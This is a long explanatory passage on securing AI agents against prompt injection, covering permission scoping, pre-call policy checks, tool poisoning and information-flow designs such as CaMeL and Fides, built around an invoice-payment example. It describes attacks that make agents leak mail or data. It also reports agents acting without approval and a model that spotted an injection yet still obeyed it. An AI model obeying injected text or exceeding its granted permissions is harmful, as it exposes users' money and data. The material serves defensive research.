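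Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside data and software. The MCP specification of November 2025 bases authorisation for remote tools on OAuth. The agent's software must request a token for a specific server. That server must reject tokens issued for other servers and may not pass the agent's token to another service. A malicious calendar tool therefore can't use its token to open the mailbox. A server can also ask for another scope when a call needs one. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and each server defines its own scopes, so a careless developer can put every function behind a single scope. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the security of such controls depends on careful implementation as well as the protocol.

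Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they don't prevent the invoice attack, which needs only seconds.

Giving the agent accounts of its own can make up for coarse scopes. The user could set up a separate mailbox for the agent and a rule that forwards the plumber's messages to it. Permission to read "all mail" in that mailbox would then cover only those messages. A separate bank account holding £300 would cap the loss at that amount, even if the bank offered no spending limits for agents. The user can close either account without affecting their main ones. A company can get a similar result by putting a small program between the agent and the mailbox. The program holds the broad token, passes on only messages that match the grant, and never shows the token to the model.

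Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found much cruder controls than these. They could not set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail freely. Anthropic's Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no setting to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but an old session kept it. Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

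### Testing whether permissions fit the task

A developer can also find unnecessary permissions by experiment. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aletheia* for coding agents, which read rule files in a project's folder to learn its conventions. An attacker who can edit such a file can add an instruction to upload the project's data.

Aletheia uses a language model to translate the rule file into a list of the permissions it requests, such as reading an archive, running a transfer program and connecting to a certain server. It then runs the coding task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with all these permissions. Next it repeats the task once for each permission, removing only that permission and leaving the rule file unchanged. If the finished program passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task did not need it, and Aletheia flags the file. Before flagging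 a file, Aletheia checks that removing the permission reduces access, because removing a permission for one file makes no difference if another permission covers the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the experiment and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Tests of the harmless files took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every test used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same small task, renaming a function in a Python program. This task does not require contact with an outside server, so a request to upload something stands out. Aletheia would miss an attack that misused a permission the task needed, since removing that permission would also break the task.

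The method should also work for the invoice agent. A developer could give it a test mailbox and a simulated bank, remove its permission to send mail, and see whether the plumber still receives the correct amount. An agent that succeeds when each permission is removed separately may still fail when all of them are removed. For example, if the invoice is in both the mailbox and a shared folder, the agent can do without either source but not both. A failed run does not prove that the removed permission is necessary, since agents also fail for other reasons.

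Many products let users decide what an agent can access, and users tend to grant too much. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. Some requests included data that the task did not need. Only 3 per cent of participants never shared unnecessary data, and only 18.7 per cent made the appropriate choice for at least 90 per cent of the data types they saw. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and over a third of the time when they recognised that it was not.

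Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions. It combines a language model, which is given a person's earlier choices, with collaborative filtering, the technique that shopping sites use to recommend what similar customers liked. It predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Participants had allowed sharing in 69 per cent of the test decisions, so always answering "allow" would have been right that often. Without any record of a person's choices, the model was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9 per cent. Its most confident predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate but covered only 25.9 per cent of requests.

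The model was right only 59.1 per cent of the time on payment details, where it mostly erred by refusing what users would have allowed. Across all types of data, it would have approved 15.2 per cent of the requests that users wanted to refuse. A more basic problem is that it learns what people choose, and people overshare, so even a perfect version would reproduce their mistakes. It could save users from repeated questions about their taste in films, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do with a bank account.

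Websites could also set their own limits. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each site publish a file listing what agents may do there. A site could forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour, or require human confirmation before they submit a form. Browser software can check such rules before each click. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret.

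Marro and colleagues want to give sites an alternative to blocking all agents, so their manifests mainly protect websites. Agents can ignore the manifests, and site owners cannot know what a user has authorised. A dishonest owner could permit everything or put prompt injections in the guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise agent developers to treat the file as untrusted. Agents should let a manifest narrow their permissions but never widen them. Marro and colleagues built working software to read and generate the files, but did not test how the system would work among real sites and agents.

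### The cost of narrow permissions

The drawback of the minimal grant is that the user must look up the plumber, confirm the account and set a limit, which is much of the work of paying the bill.

For recurring bills, where single-use permissions are a nuisance, a standing grant with tight limits is a reasonable compromise. The user could allow one payment a month to the plumber's saved account, up to £300, and renew the permission once a year. An attacker would have more opportunities than with a single-use grant, but could at worst send the real plumber £300 a month. Standing access to the whole mailbox would be much more dangerous, because every new message adds to what an attacker could steal. The user also needs to be able to change a standing grant, such as when the plumber moves to another bank. Only 6 of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or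 revoke permissions.

Some tasks do not fit such limits. An agent that handles invoices from new suppliers cannot have a fixed list of payees, and an agent that manages a mailbox has to read mail from strangers. Meta concedes that its rule is awkward for agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. For these tasks, the user can accept a higher risk, confirm unusual cases, or give up some of the automation. For paying bills, confirming only new payees seems best, since most households rarely add them.

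Even a well-chosen grant permits some harmful actions, because it covers a class of actions and the harm often depends on the details of a particular action. The plumber may send the same invoice twice, or an attacker with access to the plumber's email may change the amount from £120 to £290. Both payments go to the right account and stay below the limit. Stopping them requires comparing each payment with what the user owes.

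## Checking each tool call before it runs

The harness can make that comparison in a check that every call must pass before it runs. The check takes the tool's name, the arguments the model has filled in, the user's task, and the state of the session, such as what the agent has already paid. It compares these with a list of rules, called the policy, and returns one of three outcomes. If the outcome is "allow", the harness runs the call. If it is "deny", the model gets an error message and can try something else. If it is "ask", the call waits for the user.

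Tools often don't check whether a call is allowed before running it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes test environments for customer-service agents in which the booking tool carries out any well-formed request, even one to cancel a non-refundable reservation. The company's rules exist only in a document that the model is supposed to follow.

Showing the model the rules reduces forbidden calls but does not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5 per cent of the threat scenarios when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8 per cent when it had. Three other models, which only had to judge proposed calls, let through between 10 and 17 per cent of the attacks. A deterministic check blocks the remaining forbidden calls if someone can write the rule as a condition on the call.

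### A policy for the invoice

Suppose the plumber has quoted £120 and the user has saved the plumber's bank account. A short policy could look like this:

```
deny   pay          if the agent has already paid once in this task
allow  pay          if payee = plumber's saved account and amount <= £120
ask    pay          if payee = plumber's saved account and amount <= £300
allow  search_mail  if sender = plumber's address
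allow  read_mail    if sender = plumber's address
allow  send_mail    if the only recipient = the user's own address
deny   everything else
```

The harness reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches the tool call. It stores the account, the addresses and the amounts where the model cannot edit them.

In a normal run, the agent finds an invoice for £120 and proposes to pay that amount to the saved account. The agent has not paid before, so the first rule does not apply. The second rule applies, so the harness makes the payment.

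In an attack, the planted paragraph leads the model to propose sending an email to the attacker's address. The recipient is not the user, so no earlier rule matches the call and the harness refuses it under the last rule. The harness refuses the earlier search for the bank's email under the same rule. The wording of the planted paragraph makes no difference, because the paragraph is not an input to the check.

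The policy also handles the two payments that a plain £300 limit would allow. The first rule blocks payment of a second copy of the invoice, and the harness asks the user about an invoice altered to £290. The attacker could still get the agent to send the user a misleading message, because the policy checks a message's recipient but not its text.

### Rules that a model drafts and revises

Few users will write rules like these for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model draft the policy and uses ordinary code to enforce it. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. The rule also specifies whether to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation to the model when a call is blocked. Rules that forbid calls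 take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A company can add fixed rules that the drafted ones cannot override.

The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It often cannot know then what the task requires. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the agent can learn only from the email that this involves posting a summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after a tool returns a result.

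Progent applies a new policy automatically if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If the new policy allows even one additional call, it counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the two policies. Hostile text can therefore influence the draft of a new policy but cannot add a permission without approval. In the tests, 6 per cent of updates were expansions.

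Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, mail, chat and travel tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this experiment, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0 per cent depends more on how well GPT-4o drafted the policies than on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would recognise a malicious address. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because these need no extra permission.

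Automatic narrowing is risky for payments. In the Slack example, Progent first allows messages to anyone, then narrows the rule to Alice's account once a tool returns the account's name. If the initial policy allowed payments to anyone, a forged invoice could lead Progent to narrow it to the forger's account, and the solver would accept the change because the new policy allows less than the old one. The policy therefore has to specify the payee from the start.

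### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

A single policy for the whole task causes trouble when one step needs a permission that would be dangerous in another. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example from coding, in which a main agent divides a repair among sub-agents. A "runner" runs the tests and a "patcher" edits the code. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an instruction to put a new signing key, known to the attacker, in a source file. The repair requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the whole task lets the runner make this change too.

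CapScope sets its limits before the agent opens any file. A separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, based only on the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into an upper limit on permissions for the session. When the orchestrator delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness grants only those within the limit. The orchestrator's model can influence how the permissions are divided, but it cannot raise the limit. In the example, the runner gets no write permission, so the harness blocks the new key while the patcher can still repair the code.

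Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with injected text in five places and three trials of each combination. Without restrictions, agents carried out the injected action in 47 of 75 runs. A general list of forbidden operations reduced this only to 46, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that the list did not cover. The strongest alternative, a policy tailored to the task but shared by all agents, reduced it to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3.

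| Location of the injected text | Attacks executed under the shared task policy | Attacks executed under CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| Project description (README) | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repository instruction file (AGENTS.md) | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill file (a reusable prompt) | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Comment in the source code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Tool output (test results) | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

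The instruction file is probably the most dangerous place for injected text because the agent loads it automatically and the orchestrator is usually the first to read it. The text can then shape the subtasks and the permissions that the orchestrator requests for them. The zero results are encouraging but come from few runs with one model, Qwen3.5-Flash. Even if the runs were independent, zero in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 per cent.

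CapScope and the shared policy each completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. The average CapScope run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because the model kept retrying blocked actions. Two of CapScope's seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out a necessary permission. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but the orchestrator did not pass it to the patcher. The other three runs repaired the code but reached the time limit.

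An invoice agent could be divided the same way, with one sub-agent that reads the plumber's mail and another that makes the payment. Progent's updates are necessary for Alice's to-do list, but limits fixed in advance suit the invoice agent better because the user already knows whom to pay and roughly how much.

### Permissions drawn from the user's message

Companies often give an agent broad permissions because some of its tasks need them. An agent allowed to export customer records for one department can then export them even when someone has only asked for a summary. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a gateway that turns each request into a short-lived "intent certificate". The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the items and amounts involved, and an expiry time. A model or a set of rules derives it from the user's own message,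 never from attachments, web pages or tool results. The certificate can only narrow the company's standing permissions.

The gateway hides tools that the request does not need and checks the arguments of calls to the rest. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, a call with 2,350 does not match the request. The gateway can execute a call, deny it, ask for clarification, save a draft, calculate the call's effects before running it or require confirmation.

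Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with three open-weight models. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway executed no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. It completed none of the 108 harmless tasks outright. A third ended as drafts for review, and in most of the others the model produced a malformed call. Because the system finished almost nothing, the absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that the gateway is safe. In a separate test without certificates, the company's standing rules, which turn many actions into drafts, had also prevented unsafe execution.

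The main difficulty was writing accurate certificates. The models identified the type of action correctly for 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact items for only 18 to 58 per cent. For a payment, the exact payee and amount matter most, which is another reason to have the user enter them.

### Destinations, links and sandboxes

A check in the harness covers only the calls that pass through it. A program started by the harness can then open files and network connections by itself. CapScope may allow `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, but those tests are code from the project and may contain anything. Developers therefore run tools in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to files and connections the tool does not need. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends using the operating system's built-in mechanisms, such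 as AppContainer on Windows and AppArmor or SELinux on Linux.

For network traffic, the agency recommends a filtering proxy, a program that handles all outgoing connections and allows only listed addresses and methods. The invoice agent would need to reach its mail provider, the bank and the model's server. A proxy can stop a leak that the tool-call check missed, but it cannot replace that check, because the mail provider has to be on the list and the agent could still email data to an attacker through it. An ordinary proxy also cannot read the full address on an encrypted connection, only the site's name, unless the company lets it decrypt the traffic.

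Rules about links must check the part of the address that determines which site receives the request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) includes tests for two common tricks: registering a domain that merely ends in the same letters as an approved one, and putting the approved name before an @ sign, where software treats it as a login name. The harness should also repeat the check after every redirect, because an approved page may forward the request elsewhere. If a tool needs only a few fixed pages, the developer can list their complete addresses, which leaves no room to add stolen text to the link. An agent that browses freely needs a broader rule, such as allowing only publicly indexed addresses, which the Frontier Model Forum describes.

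### Attacks through the tools

The invoice policy relies on `pay` and `read_mail` being the tools the user meant to install. Under MCP, a tool's supplier writes its description, and the harness copies this text into the prompt. A malicious supplier can put instructions there, an attack called tool poisoning. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the description can include instructions to send a file with a different, legitimate tool.

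Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried 45 such attacks on 18 models in July 2026, using OpenAI's plain interface and 11 popular frameworks for building agents. The attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the valid runs, usually meaning that the agent issued the call the attacker wanted. A planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's test server in 12 per cent of these successes. In about half of the successes, the agent instead called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained, so a policy should treat every tool's supplier as a destination for data.

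Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro. The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only ten runs, but in four of these its output identified the text as a prompt injection and the model still made the attacker's call. The choice of framework mattered much less, since none of the frameworks checks tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better than most by accident, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all.

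Look-alike tools exploit how software finds tools by name. The NSA warns that some systems search public registries as well as local software, so an attacker can publish a tool under a matching name and have the system load it. App stores for earlier assistants had similar weaknesses. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, cited in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), found weak vetting, arbitrary names and changes made after approval.

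Changes after approval are a particular problem for agents because MCP has no built-in way to tie an approval to one version of a tool's description (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026). The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless tool at installation, then changed the tool's instructions after the second use. The server then got the agent to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted tool. A supplier can also return to an older version with known flaws, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026).

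Developers can use pinning and signatures as well as the allow lists that the six agencies recommend. With pinning, the harness stores a fingerprint of a tool's name, description and arguments when the tool is approved, and refuses the tool if the fingerprint later changes. MCP-Scan, one of the products reviewed in *MCP-DPT* (2026), combines pinning and allow lists with a scan for suspicious descriptions. Scanning alone is unreliable. A pattern-based scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of harmless descriptions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposal called ETDI, in which suppliers sign their tool definitions and cannot alter a published version.

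A signature, like Alibaba Cloud's valid certificate, identifies the supplier but does not make the content safe. Pinning a remote tool's description is also not enough, because the supplier can change the code on its server without changing the description. A company can prevent this by running a reviewed copy on its own machines, but it must then install security updates itself.

### Incomplete and mistaken rules

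*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) simulated the worst case by replacing sub-agents' instructions with the attacker's. Up to 42 per cent of these injections succeeded without enforced policies, and none of 735 succeeded with them, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. This result applies only to attacks that the policy forbids.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested four versions of a check against 33 attack variants to measure how much the details of a rule matter. A list of approved tools let through 27 of the variants. Simple checks on the arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. Permissions tied to the task, combined with a rule against sending out confidential data, let through 1. The variants included extra recipients in a list, numbers written as text, and file paths that lead out of the permitted folder. The simple and careful argument checks performed equally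 well in simulated attacks that did not vary the arguments, so a test with a fixed set of attacks would have missed the difference between them. In the invoice policy, the rule about "the only recipient" has to cover anyone copied or blind-copied.

Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are especially hard to check because one line can contain several commands and an approved program can start others. CapScope splits a line into its parts, checks each one and rejects any command embedded in another's arguments. But it always allows search programs such as `grep`, which can read files that a sub-agent isn't permitted to read. A payment tool that takes only a payee and an amount is much easier to control, so an agent that pays bills should not have a shell.

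Policies drafted by a model can fail if the model has read hostile text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on careful prompting to protect its policy updates, and recommends that a separate, isolated model evaluate those updates. Progent's approval step limits the damage only if the person approving notices the bad rule. Mistakes also happen without an attacker. *PolicyGuard* (2026) warns that code translated from a written policy may not capture all of it, even if the code runs flawlessly. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing policies like software, with test cases for every rule, scenarios written by independent people, and deliberate errors in the rules to see whether the tests catch them.

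Even a well-tested policy allows some attacks. In the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, the strictest check still allowed a false statement in a permitted report and a phishing link in a permitted email, and more checks on arguments would not have helped. Similarly, the invoice policy can check that £118 is going to the plumber and is below the quoted price, but not whether the plumber or an attacker wrote that figure in the invoice.

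## Separating untrusted data from the agent's instructions

A check before a tool call compares the call's values with a rule, but it has no record of where those values came from. It also evaluates each call separately. An agent that is allowed to read private files and write a report can therefore copy private text into the report. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this gap in CapScope and leave it to other controls.

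Several designs assume that an attacker can fool any model that reads untrusted content, and they arrange the software so that a fooled model cannot choose the agent's next action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Each design makes the agent less general by deliberately ruling out some tasks.

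### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In the most restrictive design, the action selector, the model translates the user's request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. For example, a customer-service bot can send a customer a link to their last order. This design keeps outsiders' text from reaching the model, but it also prevents the agent from reading an invoice and acting on it.

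In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls using only the user's request, and the harness then runs only those calls. In the invoice example, the model would list calls to search for the plumber's mail, read the latest invoice and make a payment. The planted paragraph contains instructions to search for the bank's mail and send a message, but the harness would run neither call because neither is on the list.

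The model still fills in the details after reading the mail, so text in the mail can change the amount or the payee. A short list of tools is also little help if the tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. A hidden instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

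The map-reduce design restricts what the agent receives from each document. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may only answer yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then use a malicious file only to get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a convincing invoice.

### A second model without tools

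In 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible arrangement called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and shows the privileged model only the variable names. In the invoice case, the privileged model sends a query for the amount due, receives the name `$amount`, and issues a call to pay the plumber `$amount`. The harness inserts the number when it runs the call.

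The quarantined model may obey instructions planted in the text it reads, but all it can do is return a wrong answer. The harm depends on what else it has read and where the answer goes. If it drafts a reply with private mail in its prompt, an injected instruction can make it hide some of that mail in the draft as non-printing characters, which even a careful user would probably miss. If the answer has to be a number, the model can hide much less in it.

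### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues extended the two-model design in CaMeL, published in 2025. The privileged model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted, Python-like language before any tool has returned anything. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
1  mail   = read_mail(sender = plumber.address, newest = true)
2  amount = ask_quarantined("total due", mail, output = number)
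3  if amount <= 120:
4      pay(payee = plumber.saved_account, amount = amount)
5  else:
6      ask_user(amount)
```

CaMeL's custom interpreter runs the program and attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. The capability lists the sources the value came from (its provenance) and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their capabilities, and the interpreter checks these against a policy before each tool call. The content of the email can affect which of the program's existing lines run, but it cannot add new ones.

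The Frontier Model Forum counts CaMeL as a deterministic control because the interpreter enforces the policy without needing to detect an attack. However, a model still writes the program and may misread the user's request. The interpreter also has to be sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of a Python-like language because features such as exceptions and reflection (which lets a program inspect itself) make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for the purpose.

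### Fides and the rules for labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out formal rules for such records. Their system, Fides, gives each value a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Confidentiality is the set R of people who may read the value. When a tool or model derives a value from two others, their labels combine:

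```
(i1, R1) + (i2, R2) = (i, R1 ∩ R2)
where i = T if i1 = i2 = T, and otherwise i = U
```

Data derived from several inputs is labeled untrusted if any input is untrusted, and readable only by people who may read every input. By default, a model's output takes the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the harness cannot tell which parts the model used.

Before a tool call, the harness can check two conditions:

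- **Integrity:** a consequential call may run only if the combined label of the call and all its arguments is trusted. The label of the call itself comes from the prompt that led the model to choose it.
- **Confidentiality:** a call may send an argument to a group of recipients C only if C ⊆ R, meaning that every recipient is among the argument's permitted readers.

The confidentiality condition doesn't prevent injection by itself, but it limits what an injected instruction can leak.

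These conditions would stop nearly all of an ordinary agent's useful work. Once the agent had read one email from a stranger, its whole prompt would be untrusted and it could take no further consequential action. Fides therefore hides a tool result in a variable whenever showing it to the planning model would make the prompt's label more restrictive, but leaves trusted fields visible. Unlike CaMeL, Fides queries the planning model again after each step, so the model can react to what it is allowed to see.

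Sometimes the planning model needs information from text that is hidden from it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. It can query a quarantined model whose output is restricted to yes or no. A policy can allow actions based on that output because a single bit is too small to carry an instruction.

### The invoice with labels

In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated a mail's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. With the same convention, the invoice program produces these labels:

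| Line | Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The task and the £120 limit | Trusted | Anyone |
| 1 | `mail` | Untrusted | User, plumber |
| 2 | `amount` | Untrusted | User, plumber |
| 3 | Whether `amount` is at most 120 | Untrusted, one bit | User, plumber |
| 4 | `plumber.saved_account` | Trusted | User, plumber |
| Attack | A message from the bank | Untrusted | User, bank |
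| Attack | A text that combines the bank's message with the invoice | Untrusted | User |

In CaMeL, the theft fails because no line of the program reads the bank's mail or sends anything. In Fides, the planning model doesn't see the planted paragraph unless it asks to inspect the whole mail. If it does so and then tries to send the bank's mail to the attacker, the call fails the integrity condition because it is now untrusted, and the confidentiality condition because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the bank's message.

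Unlike an address-book rule, the confidentiality condition also protects against an attacker who has taken over the plumber's account, because the plumber is not permitted to read the bank's message.

The strict integrity condition also blocks the legitimate payment in line 4. The payee is trusted but the amount is untrusted, so the combined label is untrusted. The developer needs a separate rule for each argument, which Fides supports. For a payment, the rules would require a trusted payee and allow any amount up to the user's limit. The policy would also have to accept the single untrusted bit from line 3, which decides whether the payment happens.

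### Contracts for individual arguments

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe PACT, a system they built to limit which tool arguments untrusted data may supply. Every tool has a contract that assigns each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. In an email, the recipient is a target and the text is content. If the user asks for an email to be sent, a web page may supply the text but not the recipient.

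PACT ranks sources by trust, from trusted constants through the user and tool outputs down to external content. Each value v carries its set of origins O, its trust level τ, and a set B of obligations, which are checks it still has to pass. Mixing two values gives:

```
O = O1 ∪ O2      τ = min(τ1, τ2)      B = B1 ∪ B2
```

A call runs only if every argument has at least the trust its role requires, has no origin that the contract forbids, and has no outstanding obligations. Ordinary processing never raises a value's trust. A designated trusted procedure can certify a value that fails a check, but only for a particular role.

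In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues removed the record of where text came from across steps. The share of attacks stopped fell from 100 to 80 per cent, because untrusted text could lose its label when it passed through an intermediate tool. Removing the roles instead did not change security, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

PACT's automatic rules classify account numbers as targets. PACT would therefore refuse a payment to an account number taken from an invoice unless a trusted procedure certified the number, for example by matching it with a payee the user had already saved.

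### False data

Now suppose the plumber is new and the user has no saved account for them, so the account number has to come from the invoice. Its label is "untrusted, from a mail sent from the plumber's address" whether it was written by the plumber or by an attacker who controls the plumber's mailbox. If the agent rejects all untrusted account numbers, it can't pay an honest invoice, but if it accepts them, it will also pay a forged one. Labels record where a value came from, which isn't enough to establish that the value is correct.

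The same problem arises with other facts, such as a product's brand or rating on a shopping site. The designers of these systems generally exclude such attacks from their guarantees.

An agent can protect itself by getting the critical fact from a source the attacker does not control. COBRA, a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, asks the user for security-critical values that no authorised source can supply. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that it asked in 20 of 22 test cases where such a value was missing. In a follow-up with 11 tasks, a simulated user supplied the value. COBRA completed the harmless versions of ten tasks, and no attack succeeded. When the simulated user instead told it to use the record on file, it completed none.

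When an agent pays a plumber's invoice, asking the user for the account number adds protection only if the user gets the number from a source other than the invoice, for example by phoning the plumber on a known number. The amount is easier to protect because the user already has a quote.

### The limits of each guarantee

| Design | What untrusted content cannot do | What it can still influence | What the guarantee assumes |
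|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Add a tool call to the plan | Arguments of the planned calls | The harness enforces the plan |
| Dual LLM | Reach the model that chooses the calls | The quarantined model's answers | The harness keeps the contents of variables hidden |
| CaMeL | Add a line to the program, or make a call that violates the policy | Values and branches that the policy permits | Correct interpreter, policies and source records |
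| Fides | Cause a call that breaks the label conditions | Arguments that the policy leaves open | Correct labels; trustworthy user messages, models and tool descriptions |
| PACT | Supply an argument whose role forbids it | Permitted text, and the choice of tool | Correct roles and source records |

Fides assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so in a tool poisoning attack, a malicious supplier's description would enter the prompt with a trusted label. Fides would also treat an attacker's text as trusted if the user pasted it into the request.

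The confidentiality guarantee in Fides is also limited, because it covers only explicit flows, in which private data or something computed from it is passed in an argument to a call. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails the plumber only when the bank's message shows enough money in the account, the plumber learns something about the balance just by receiving an email. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover this, but judged it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid outside communication after the agent had read anything private.

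### Results on simulated tools

The original 2025 Fides experiments used AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In them, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against Fides with the checks. But when nobody attacked, Fides with its policies completed only 52.5 per cent of banking tasks and 59 per cent of office tasks, compared with 98.8 and 75 per cent for the ordinary agent. Part of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Using a stronger model, o1, raised Fides's completion of travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

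The labels in this test were unusually favourable because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that the conditions work when the labels are right, but it provides little evidence of how well a developer would label a real mailbox.

PACT's results illustrate that difficulty. On 20 real MCP tools, its automatic process assigned the correct role to 87.1 per cent of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4 per cent. It still stopped every AgentDojo attack with each of the three strongest models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 46.4 per cent of harmless tasks, against 30.9 per cent for CaMeL as Fan and colleagues ran it and 59.8 per cent for an undefended agent. The attacks were weak, since even the undefended agent resisted 88.9 per cent of them. All these models are now old, so the gap between defended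 and undefended agents is more informative than the completion rates.

Developers have since used label tracking outside simulated mail and banking tools. *Flowsh* (2026), for example, applies information-flow control to a command shell for agents.

### Can web tasks be planned in advance?

The usual objection to these designs is that real tasks are too unpredictable. On a website, the effect of a click depends on the current page, and some buttons appear only after earlier clicks. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that planned everything in advance with one that chose each step as it went. The planning agent stopped early more often and reached a final answer less often. It was best suited to highly structured, predictable sites.

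Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, reply that the difficulty lies in the interface, not the tasks. They classified by hand the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. An ordinary program written in advance could do 81 per cent of them, and the other 19 per cent also needed a quarantined model to interpret text. None required a new plan partway through. They assumed that every site offers a complete, trustworthy set of functions such as "search products" or "post comment", but the existing programming interface of the benchmark's forum site covered only 33 per cent of that site's tasks.

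The same research group then tested the idea by building an agent, Baya, and writing the missing functions for four test sites itself (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*). Baya writes a program from the user's request and the descriptions of these functions, tests it on made-up responses, and only then runs it on the site. If the program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times, but the model revising it receives only error messages from the trusted functions and no website content.

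| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step-by-step agent with the same functions and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

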